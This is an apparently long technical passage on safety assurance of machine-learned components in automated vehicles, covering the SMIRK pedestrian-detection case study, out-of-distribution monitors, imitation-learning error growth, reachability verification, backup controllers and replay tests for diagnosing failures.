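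Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK, which has a much narrower ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The weather is clear and the sun is overhead, so the accident in the low evening sun would fall outside SMIRK's ODD.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one and the detection passes two further checks, the car brakes at full power.

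The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which could also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The requirements let the network miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in up to 7% of images, but allow only one false detection per thousand images. The limit on false detections is much stricter because a single one may be enough to start the brakes, whereas the network can still detect a missed pedestrian a tenth of a second later.

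The thresholds have a weaker basis. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, a figure that Borg and colleagues took from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They confirmed that SMIRK could reach it but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. They also kept the limit of one missed image in five, although SMIRK processes 10 images per second and the car at the crossing processes 30. The same limit therefore allows longer gaps in SMIRK, where five images cover half a second rather than a sixth of a second.

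### What the training data must contain

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 requirements for the data, grouped by the four properties AMLAS uses. For example, the pedestrians and crossings must be of types found in the UK, and the images must cover the distances at which the car has to decide. Each labelled box must contain the entire pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. If a box cut off an outstretched arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it did not.

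They then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against this list. The camera's resolution and position were suitable, but the videos contained no British pelican crossings, fog, sunset or people running. Most of the pedestrians were far closer than 50 metres. The team concluded that the collection was not sufficient for a safety case, though such data can help developers refine their requirements.

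A network trained on JAAD missed small pedestrians more often than large ones. Gauerhof and colleagues measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, rising to 62% if something hid more than three-quarters of the person. The shortage of distant pedestrians in the data may have contributed, but small figures are harder for any detector because they contain fewer pixels. JAAD's labels follow each person from image to image, but the team did not yet have a processing pipeline that could produce the evidence needed to test the limit of one missed image in five.

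Borg and colleagues avoided such gaps by generating their own images in the simulator. They used eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and distances. They also included 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent objects the car must not brake for. The simulator labels every pixel automatically, which removes human labelling errors.

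The developers divided the images by figure. They trained the network on two men, one woman and the cylinder, tested it on another man and woman, and kept a child, a businesswoman and a male road worker for the final verification. A network that had only memorised the training figures would do badly on the new ones. The images can't show how well the network performs on girls or female road workers, because the simulator's catalogue has neither.

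All this work on data addresses errors in the model. A processor that multiplies incorrectly will do so whichever images the developers collected.

### SMIRK's results

The pedestrian detector in SMIRK is YOLOv5s, a small, fast network with about 7.5 million weights. It gives each possible pedestrian a confidence value, and SMIRK ignores detections with values below 0.448. The developers chose this threshold to keep false detections on their own images to one per thousand.

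Engineers who had not helped develop the model then tested it on 208,884 new images. The table compares the detector alone with the detector plus a check that rejects unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
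| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced twice as many false detections as the requirement allows. Many of them were pyramids, a shape absent from its training data. The check rejected all the pyramids and brought the rate of false detections well below the limit.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK with the check met all its requirements, but it did not meet the one in the last row. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and SMIRK had them in 2.3%. The team compared that result with a limit of 3% instead.

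The percentages in the first two rows are also easy to misread, because the team divided by all images, including some with no pedestrian. Of the pedestrians within 80 metres, the detector alone found 99.9%, and the detector with the check found 98.0%.

The engineers also measured the results separately for groups such as children, running pedestrians and people at the edge of the image. The detector alone found only 84% of the people at the edge, who were partly out of view. It missed about 6% of the images of children, but nearly all of those children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the distance the requirements cover. Developers need separate results because a learned weakness affects some people or scenes more than others. Random bit flips from particle strikes do not depend on who is in view, so engineers testing for them would have little reason to sort pedestrians by age.

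### How the check rejected a road worker

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Because it is trained only on the training images, it usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK calculates the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, and rejects the object if the result exceeds 0.004.

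The developers first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. It responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object took up too little of the image to make much difference. They therefore gave it only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. Even then it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK switches the check off for objects less than 10 metres away.

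The check removed false detections but also rejected real people. Within 50 metres, the number of missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927. Most of the additional misses were of the road worker. Over all distances, misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The autoencoder's training data probably included nothing like his working clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single bad image can remove a person for the rest of the encounter. This helps explain why sequences with several misses became so much more common.

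SMIRK still met the 7% limit because the other pedestrians kept the average low. A separate limit for each type of pedestrian would have made the road worker's result harder to overlook, although SMIRK found even him in 96% of images.

The check does not distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK brakes for neither. Borg and colleagues consider this acceptable because a driver is in control of the car. A car without a driver would need a different response to unfamiliar objects, such as slowing down.

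The autoencoder also cannot find a pedestrian the detector missed, because it examines only the boxes the detector drew. For the same reason, when an execution fault such as a bit flip removes a box, the check could not restore it, though it might reject a false box that a bit flip created over an empty road.

### What the simulated tests leave unproved

The team also tested the complete braking system. From the 2,430 possible combinations of their listed speeds, distances, directions and figures, they chose 25 that covered every pair of values. They ran each one as planned and again with its numbers changed at random by up to 10%. SMIRK braked in all of these runs and in none of the tests with geometric shapes. The network took a median of 22 milliseconds per image and never more than 52, within the 100 milliseconds available.

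Even if the 50 pedestrian tests had been a random sample of encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of encounters. A test also counted as successful if SMIRK braked but could not prevent a collision, which happened in two of the 25 planned scenarios.

In one of these, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards it, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost that speed. Hard braking from that distance should have slowed the car to between 3 and 4 m/s. The team measured no delay between the radar's warning and the brake command, so the network was probably not the cause. The radar may have given its warning late, or the simulated brakes may have responded slowly.

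The simulator most limits the evidence about false detections. Its scenes contain only what the developers put there and hardly vary apart from moving clouds. The low false-detection rate therefore applies to a handful of geometric shapes, not to the tree trunks, signs and animals beside a real road. The simulator also simplifies radar by making every pedestrian reflect it in the same way and every shape reflect it like a sphere.

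The training and test images come from the same simulator, so good results do not show that the network would recognise people in photographs. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not systematically analysed how their safety case would carry over to a real vehicle. They also cite their earlier finding that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators.

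The sixth stage of AMLAS becomes important when a model is moved to a car's computer, where SMIRK has never run. Developers list their assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software libraries, and check them against the real vehicle. In the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and this library stores the weights with fewer digits. The rounded weights define a slightly different function from the one that the developers verified, so they have to repeat the verification tests on the car's computer. These tests can reveal wrong outputs caused by an inaccurate model or by a fault in running it, whereas the data checks can reveal only weaknesses of the model.

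### Detecting unfamiliar scenes on the road

Tests before release cannot cover every scene, so developers add checks that run while the car is driving. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detecting unfamiliar input as only one part of this monitoring. Cars also need checks on sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, response times and the model's outputs. These checks detect different problems, and only some of them also respond to execution faults.

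| Check | What it can reveal | Does it detect execution faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Input unlike the training data | Rarely, because the input is unchanged |
| Prediction of misses | Images in which the detector probably overlooked someone | Possibly, if it uses the detector's internal values |
| Calibrated confidence | Detections that are probably wrong | Not reliably, because a fault can also corrupt the confidence |
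| Plausibility over time | Short gaps and objects that appear from nowhere | Yes, if the fault is brief |
| Second sensor | Objects that the camera network missed | Yes, if it has its own computer |
| Response time and data flow | Late or missing results | Yes, if the fault delays or stops the program |

An out-of-distribution detector, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, is meant to flag input that differs from the training data. Researchers often set such a detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and then measure what share of familiar inputs it rejects by mistake. A detector that guessed at random would reject about 95% of the familiar inputs too.

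Several members of the SMIRK team had earlier compared three such detectors in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022). They tested each detector on four networks trained to classify small photographs. To catch 95% of images from a different photograph collection, the detectors also had to reject between 46% and 72% of the familiar images. For images of random noise, that share ranged from less than 1% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on which network the detector was monitoring. Developers therefore cannot assume that a detector that works with one network will work with another.

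More recent detectors still raise many false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on agents that learn by trial and error. The best had a false-alarm rate of 37.8% when set to catch 95% of anomalies. At 10 checks per second, that rate would mean almost four false alarms every second. Those agents are not camera networks, so the figure may not apply to pedestrian detection.

### Predicting missed people and finding unknown objects

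A detector can miss a person in an ordinary scene, and an unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore built a monitor that predicts whether the detector has missed someone. It compares the internal values of the detector YOLOv8 with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. They trained the monitor so that the two agree when the detector has found everyone and disagree when it has missed someone. The car can then treat images with strong disagreement as unsafe.

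On everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. When the monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three ordinary out-of-distribution detectors raised the figure only to about 65%. The new monitor's advantage was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where YOLOv8 found 71.4% of the people with the new monitor and 67% to 68% with the ordinary detectors.

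The monitor achieves these gains by rejecting difficult images, and it doesn't help the detector find more people in them. A monitor that rejected nearly every image could score very well and still be useless in a car, so developers also need to know how many images it rejects. Even in the images the monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of the people without any warning.

Objects of an unknown kind, such as lost cargo, cause a similar problem. Detectors learn to treat anything outside their list of classes as background, so they often draw no box around such objects. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, point out that many methods only check whether an existing box contains something unfamiliar, and so cannot recover an object the detector missed. They used an image generator to insert unusual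 objects into street photographs and trained the detector to find them as an additional class called "unknown".

On a set of real road obstacles, the new detector found 474 of 557 objects, or 85.2%. An older method called VOS, which does not teach the detector to draw new boxes, found 16, or 2.9%. The new detector also produced 471 false detections, about as many as correct ones. On a second set, it found 64.6% of the objects, with two false detections for every correct one. If the car braked for every detection, it would often brake unnecessarily, so it would need another sensor or several images to confirm each object.

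### Using confidence and time

Calibrated confidence values match how often the detector is right, so they can be used to choose which detections the car should act on. Developers can correct an overconfident detector by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For a detector with a single class, such as SMIRK's, this doesn't change how the boxes rank by confidence, so the detector gets no better at separating people from other things.

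A detector that is well calibrated on familiar images can still be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar ones. Henriksson and colleagues tested three methods, one of which rejected images for which the network had low confidence. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs, which came from another collection, this method had to reject 46% to 60% of the familiar ones.

Tracking and other checks over time can fill a short gap in the detections, whether a difficult image or a brief hardware fault caused it, but they cannot fill a long run of misses.

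Misses cluster strongly in SMIRK's results. Without the autoencoder, the detector missed 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If misses were independent, two or more would occur in about 0.002% of five-image sequences. The actual figure was 0.13%, nearly 70 times as high. Developers who assumed independence would therefore greatly overestimate how many misses a tracker can correct.

### Adding a sensor with different weaknesses

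A second sensor can find a person the camera network misses in every image, if the same conditions do not impair both. Low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on radar. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as robust to changes in lighting. It also reports that research on detecting unfamiliar objects in lidar data is limited and has no dedicated driving benchmark, so developers have less evidence about when a lidar network will fail.

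The benefit also depends on how the car combines the two sensors. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and falsely reports a pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both report a pedestrian | 1.99% | 0.01% |

SMIRK uses the stricter rule, because its camera network examines an image only after the radar has found an object. The radar therefore reduces ghost braking but cannot compensate when the network misses a pedestrian. To protect against such misses, the car would have to at least slow down when only the radar detects an object, which would cause more false alarms.

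Using two different types of sensor protects against errors a model learned in training, even if one computer processes the data from both. It protects against a computer failure only if a separate computer processes the data from each sensor. A car that needs both kinds of protection therefore needs different sensors and separate computers.

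## How is a network used in vehicle control assured?

How developers assure a trained model in vehicle control depends on how the car uses the model's output. Some models only supply information to a conventional controller, which can use cautious settings when the information is doubtful. Other models issue steering or braking commands themselves, and each command affects the next input the model receives.

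### Listening for a wet road

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021), from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche, describes a classifier that detects whether the road is dry for a car's chassis control. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and the classifier labels it "dry" or "not dry". The road counts as dry only if nothing is between the tyre and the surface. The chassis control then adapts the suspension or the spoiler, for example, to the expected grip.

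In an earlier version, the chassis control limited how much the classifier could influence the car, so the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 graded the classifier only QM. The team then considered relaxing those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. Its task would stay the same, but a wrong label could do more harm, so the classifier received an ASIL B requirement not to report "dry" when the road is not dry.

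The opposite mistake, reporting "not dry" on a dry road, has no grade because it violates no safety goal and only makes the car use more cautious settings than it needs. When the classifier reports "dry" on a wet road, the chassis control is set for more grip than the tyres have.

Burton and colleagues divided their safety argument by cause. For hardware failures and software errors, they relied on developing and verifying the hardware and software under the ISO 26262 rules for ASIL B. For the network's accuracy, they adapted principles from ISO/PAS 21448, the preliminary SOTIF standard, and wrote a separate assurance case.

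### The domain model and the safe default

The accuracy argument starts with a domain model, a list of everything that could affect the sound. The team identified three main influences: the tyres, the road surface and the medium the sound travels through. It broke each into properties, such as the tyre's rubber mixture, pressure and size. Engineers used combinations of these properties to look for triggering conditions and plan tests.

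The team could not test every combination of properties. Ten properties with five values each, for example, would give almost 10 million combinations. The team used expert knowledge to reduce the number, for instance by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. It also left out combinations of properties that showed no sign of influencing each other. These shortcuts are safe only if the experts are right about how the properties affect the sound.

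The choice of algorithm made the shortcuts easier to defend. The software converts each recording into a list of numbers, which defines a point *x* in a mathematical space. Training produces a typical point for a dry road, called a prototype, and a formula that shifts this prototype to suit the current situation. If *p* is the shifted prototype and θ a fixed threshold, the rule is:

Report "dry" if the distance between *x* and *p* is at most θ. Otherwise report "not dry".

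The prototype has the same form as the processed recordings, so engineers could check whether it looked like a plausible dry road. The rule also limits the effect of small disturbances, because noise can't change the distance between *x* and *p* by more than it moves *x*. A neural network, by contrast, can amplify a small change into a very different output. Because of this limit, the team could run fewer road tests for gradual influences such as tread depth.

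The rule also gives the classifier a safe default. A sound unlike anything in the training data will usually be far from the dry prototype, so the classifier reports "not dry". The software combines predictions from several microphones and moments before it reports "dry", and reports "not dry" if they conflict.

Burton and colleagues also list several weaknesses. One prototype cannot represent every dry road, so the classifier does not generalise to completely new types of surface. In some situations, the formula shifted the dry prototype slightly towards the sounds of non-dry roads, which makes the dangerous error more likely. The distance is an imperfect measure of certainty because it does not fully account for how the numbers relate to each other. They proposed adding uncertainty estimates and a check for unfamiliar sounds while the car is driving.

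The team used field tests on test tracks and public roads to check the domain model itself. When the listed properties could not explain the classifier's behavior, the team revised the list.

The paper does not set a limit on how often the classifier may report "dry" on a wet road, and neither standard provides one. Burton and colleagues based their argument mainly on the algorithm's properties and the range of conditions tested, and recommended an assessment by an outside expert. They expect such qualitative arguments to be harder to make for deep neural networks.

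### How small steering errors grow

The tyre classifier does not control the car, and "not dry" is always a safe answer. A network that steers has no output that is always safe, because the safe steering angle depends on the road.

Developers often train steering networks by imitation. They record a human driver, pair each camera image with the driver's steering angle, and train the network to reproduce the angle. A test on recorded data compares the network's angle with the human's, image by image. The network's errors don't change the later images in this test, whereas on the road its steering determines what the camera records next.

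Even a small, steady error can take a car out of its lane within seconds. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate the effect for a car with wheelbase *L* and speed *v*. A steering error of Δδ (in radians) that lasts for *T* seconds moves the car sideways by about:

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ ÷ (2*L*)

The simulated car has a wheelbase of 3 metres, drives at 32 km/h and has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. A steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that space in 1.85 seconds. At three times the speed, this would take a third of the time.

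Whether an error lasts depends on how the network steers once the car is off-centre. In a simplified model, the network adds an error of 1 centimetre at every step, and a factor *a* describes what happens to the deviation *e* that is already there:

*e*(next) = *a* × *e* + 1 cm

- If *a* = 0.9, the network partly corrects each deviation, and the car never gets more than 10 centimetres off-centre.
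- If *a* = 1, it neither corrects deviations nor makes them worse, and the car is 50 centimetres off after 50 steps.
- If *a* = 1.1, it steers further away, and the car is more than 11 metres off after 50 steps.

On recorded data, all three networks have the same error of 1 centimetre per step, because the human driver keeps the car centred. The recordings also contain few examples of a car returning to the centre, so the network has little chance to learn how. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the result as compounding errors, in which small mistakes lead to states that are rare in the training data, where the network makes more mistakes.

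Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates well will destabilise one of them. The proof applies to networks whose output changes smoothly with the current state and is deterministic apart from simple noise. The systems are constructed worst cases, so the proof does not predict that a particular car will fail.

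Developers can reduce the problem by changing the data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. A method called DAgger collects the missing examples. Developers let the network drive, ask an expert for the correct command in every state the car reaches, add these examples to the training data and retrain. Ghalan and colleagues used a conventional path-following program as the expert and repeated these steps until their networks stayed in the lane.

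Another remedy is to have the network output several commands at once and to carry them out before giving it a new input. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends this together with more varied data. It may help for reasons besides limiting compounding errors. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), networks that chose a new command at every step almost completely failed the test tasks. Adding random delays made them perform well, though not as well as networks that planned several steps ahead. One possible reason is that human demonstrators act partly on what happened earlier, which a network that receives only the current state cannot reproduce.

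### Testing with the network at the wheel

Closed-loop simulation lets errors accumulate as they would on the road. The simulator produces an image from the car's current position, the network outputs a command, and the simulator moves the car accordingly and produces the next image. The test checks whether the car stays in its lane, avoids collisions and completes its route.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) review how researchers test learned driving systems. They give several reasons, besides accumulating errors, why good results on recorded data may not carry over to closed-loop tests. A recording contains only the path the human driver took, so a test may penalise a network for safely passing an obstacle on the other side. A network may also score well on recorded data by continuing the car's current motion while largely ignoring the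 camera.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with recorded drives | How closely the network imitates the human driver | Whether it recovers from its own mistakes |
| Driving among recorded traffic that does not react | Whether the planned path is safe and makes progress | How other drivers would respond |
| Simulation with traffic that reacts | Recovery, interaction and traffic violations | Whether real roads would give the same result |
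| Driving on real roads | How the car behaves in operation | How it compares with other systems under identical conditions |

Safety scores computed on recorded data predict closed-loop results better than distance from the human driver's path does, but they still rank some systems differently than closed-loop tests do. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend at least one test on real recordings and one in a simulator where traffic reacts to the vehicle. Even a large number of simulations covers only the drives that the developers have run.

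### Computing every state a car can reach

Reachability analysis covers infinitely many drives in one calculation. Engineers describe the car's state with numbers such as position and speed, and start with a range for each number instead of a single value. They compute every command the network could output for these ranges, then use equations of motion to find the ranges after one time step. They repeat this step by step and check whether the ranges ever include an unsafe state.

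One example is a cruise controller in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification tools. The controller's network has five layers of 20 neurons each. It receives the car's speed, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and the driver's settings, and outputs an acceleration command ten times per second. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the car ahead is 79 to 100 metres away, travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The gap therefore grows by 0.18 to 0.22 metres in the first tenth of a second, to between 79.18 and 100.22 metres.

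The car ahead then begins to brake. The tools had to prove that for the next 5 seconds, the gap would never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the car behind travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, that is 52 metres, so the requirement is much stricter than avoiding a collision. Three tools proved that the requirement held for every combination of starting values: JuliaReach in 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and CORA in 3.2.

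This proof is stronger than any number of simulated drives from the same starting ranges, but it assumes that the car ahead slows at only about 2 m/s², a quarter of hard braking, and that the network receives the exact distance and speeds. It does not cover a camera that misses the car ahead or a computer that runs the network incorrectly.

### Why larger networks are harder to verify

The calculated ranges have to include every state the car can reach, but they usually include impossible ones too. Suppose the car travels fast only when the gap is large. If the analysis stores separate ranges for speed and gap, it also includes a fast car with a small gap. The network's response to this impossible state widens the ranges at the next step, and the excess can grow until the ranges overlap with an unsafe state. The result is then inconclusive, because the car may never reach that unsafe state.

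*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes a learned planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The planner's actual paths stayed within limits, but the calculated set of states grew without bound. Larger planners followed their intended path more accurately, but their guarantees were looser.

Engineers can reduce the excess by dividing the starting ranges into smaller pieces and analysing each separately, though this takes more computing time. They can also train networks that are easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, which its developers had trained on ranges of states instead of single points.

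Camera images make verification much harder. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that also verified the cruise controller, taking 0.5 seconds in a version of the problem where the cars move in steps of a tenth of a second. The paper then applies CLIPPER to a camera-based emergency braking network. Earlier researchers had divided all distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and in 3,868 of them they could neither prove the car safe nor find a collision. CLIPPER reduced that number to 2,752, still more than a quarter of all cells. A second network generated the camera images from the distance to the obstacle, so the proofs cover only images that this network can produce.

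Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle to this kind of verification. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, no control network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that verifying even a single pass through a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For some networks that run for an unlimited time, no algorithm can answer such questions in every case.

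### A backup controller that takes over

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) states that an AI component in a highly automated car must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects errors and prevents a catastrophe. Nobody can guarantee that a large network will never make an error, so engineers add a monitor and a simple backup controller, such as one that only brakes. They then have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the network.

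At every step, the monitor predicts where the car would be if it carried out the network's next command. The car carries out the command only if the backup could still keep it safe from there. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once. So if the backup can keep the car safe at the start, it can do so at every later step, whatever the network outputs.

For example, a car may be approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres, and if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, it may travel 2 more before the backup takes over. The monitor therefore has to be set to switch to the backup when the obstacle is at least 33 metres away.

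This calculation depends on the grip of the road. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s², the backup needs 58 metres to stop the car. A monitor acting on a false report of a dry road would still not switch to the backup until the obstacle was 33 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Engineers therefore have to verify the assumptions about brakes, road and sensors as well as the switching rule.

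A backup can protect against both inaccurate models and execution faults if the monitor and the backup have their own computer and their own information about the surroundings.

Some researchers train a second network to act as the safety filter, but that network then needs assurance too. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* tested such a filter and found that it frequently let the system enter unsafe states. Training had enforced the safety condition only at sampled states, so the condition was not guaranteed to hold between them. The paper proposes formally verifying the complete control loop instead.

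Backups also have drawbacks. Guan and colleagues warn that a strict monitor can leave the car stuck or make it brake so often that other drivers run into it, while a lenient one offers little protection.

### Learned planners and end-to-end driving

Most automated cars divide driving among separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can check each module against its own specification and replace one without checking the whole car again. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this approach reaches its limits as prediction and planning begin to depend on each other. The prediction module may forecast that another driver will give way because the car plans to go first, while the planning module has the car go first because of that forecast. The cars can then collide even if every value passed between the modules is valid.

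End-to-end systems use one network, or several connected ones, trained to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. Guan and colleagues conclude that formal verification of these systems is much less developed than testing, and that most public evidence for their safety consists of benchmark results. Some newer systems explain their decisions in words, but the explanation may not match how the system chose its path.

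Ghalan and colleagues show that mathematical bounds can be calculated for a larger network if the question is narrower. They trained four networks with 5,152 to 101,888 neurons to steer from camera images in the driving simulator CARLA. For each of two roads, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another also on fog, night and low sun. They took images at fixed positions along the route and calculated how much a change in conditions could alter the steering angle at each one, but they did not calculate where the car would go.

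They recorded every position twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example, and blended the two images:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × (*x*(fog) − *x*(clear)), with *s* between 0 and 1

The calculation therefore had one unknown number, *s*, per position instead of thousands of independent pixels. It took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers averaged the largest possible steering changes along the route and compared the result with the 0.84-degree tolerance from their lane calculation.

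On the simulated highway, the results agreed with every test drive. On the other road, a town street with tighter bends, they showed a possible weakness that ordinary tests would not reveal. For the network trained only in clear conditions, full low sun changed the average steering by 0.37 times the tolerance, so engineers who calculated the change only for full low sun would have accepted the network. But a blend with *s* = 0.6 changed the average steering by 1.87 times the tolerance.

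The bound still does not prove that the car will stay in its lane. The same network left the lane in every test drive with full low sun, although the calculated change there was small, so the result for the blend cannot by itself explain the failures. The researchers have not yet driven the car in intermediate conditions, and a blend of two images may not look like real weather. Averaging along the route can also hide a short but serious error. An error of ten times the tolerance at 5 of the 133 positions, or about 8 seconds of driving, would still leave the average below 0.4 times the tolerance. The network trained in all conditions passed the calculation for low sun on this road, but the car it steered used all 67 centimetres of spare space in the test drives.

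Closed-loop simulation and run-time monitors can still be used on much larger networks, because neither requires analysing the weights. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a rule-based guard to a trained driving network and tests the two together in closed loop under unfamiliar conditions. The guard can correct the network's output without retraining.

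A car may do well in such a test even if its network drives badly, because the guard repeatedly prevents it from crashing. Guan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report what triggers the guard, how often it intervenes, and how this affects the car's progress and comfort.

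## How can engineers tell which cause produced a failure?

To find out whether an inaccurate model or a faulty run made a car miss a pedestrian, engineers can run the same input again on a computer they trust and look at the image to decide what the correct answer was. The car could do neither of these things while it was moving.

### The replay test

Suppose the car recorded the camera image *x* and the network's output *r*, which contains no box. Engineers run the released weights on *x* using a separate, carefully checked computer. This reference copy computes *f*(*x*), and a person looks at the image and supplies the correct answer *y*.

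- If the reference copy also misses the pedestrian, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, and the engineers should suspect the model.
- If it finds the pedestrian, then *r* ≠ *f*(*x*), and they should suspect the run.
- If it makes a different mistake, such as drawing a box around a lamp post, both problems may be present.

This procedure and its refinements follow from the definitions of an inaccurate model and a faulty run, not from a published standard. Researchers make the same comparison in fault-injection experiments, but they know which run contains the fault, whereas accident investigators have to infer it.

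Repeating the run on more computers narrows down the cause.

| Reference copy | Another car's computer | The same car's computer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The trained model |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Software that all the cars share |
| Right | Right | Wrong | A lasting fault in that computer |
| Right | Right | Right | A brief fault, or an incomplete recording |

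The reference copy should not use the same software library as the car, because a bug in the library's multiplication code would produce the same wrong output in both, and the engineers would blame the model. They should also compare the weights in the car's memory with the released file before anyone restarts the computer, because a restart reloads the weights from storage and can erase a flipped bit.

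### What the car has to record

The replay test works only if engineers can reconstruct what the network received. For that, they need several records:

- **The image before and after pre-processing.** If the pre-processing software damaged the image, the network will repeat its mistake on the damaged version. Only the original camera image can reveal that the network was not to blame.
- **The network's raw output.** The list of obstacles sent to the brakes is not enough, because later software may have deleted a correct box.
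- **The exact versions** of the weights, software libraries, maps and settings.
- **The system's memory** of earlier images, such as the tracks of moving objects.
- **Hardware records,** such as corrected memory errors, restarts and temperatures.

These records take up a lot of space. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 6.2 megabytes, so a car with 11 cameras recording 30 images per second produces about 2 gigabytes per second, or 1.2 terabytes in ten minutes. Developers may therefore compress the images or keep only the last few seconds before an incident.

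Ordinary video compression changes the pixels slightly. A network that barely failed to detect a pedestrian in the original image may detect them in the compressed copy, and engineers would wrongly suspect a computer fault. A car can guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of each network input, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the image does. The hash cannot restore a lost image, but it lets engineers check whether the image they are replaying is the one the network received.

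### Why a correct run may not repeat itself

Two faultless runs of one network can give slightly different results, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor performs thousands of additions in parallel, and in some programs their order varies from run to run.

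The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter near a threshold. The SMIRK braking system, for example, ignores detections with a confidence below 0.448. If the network gave the same pedestrian a confidence of 0.4479 in one run and 0.4481 in the next, the system would ignore the pedestrian in the first run but not in the second.

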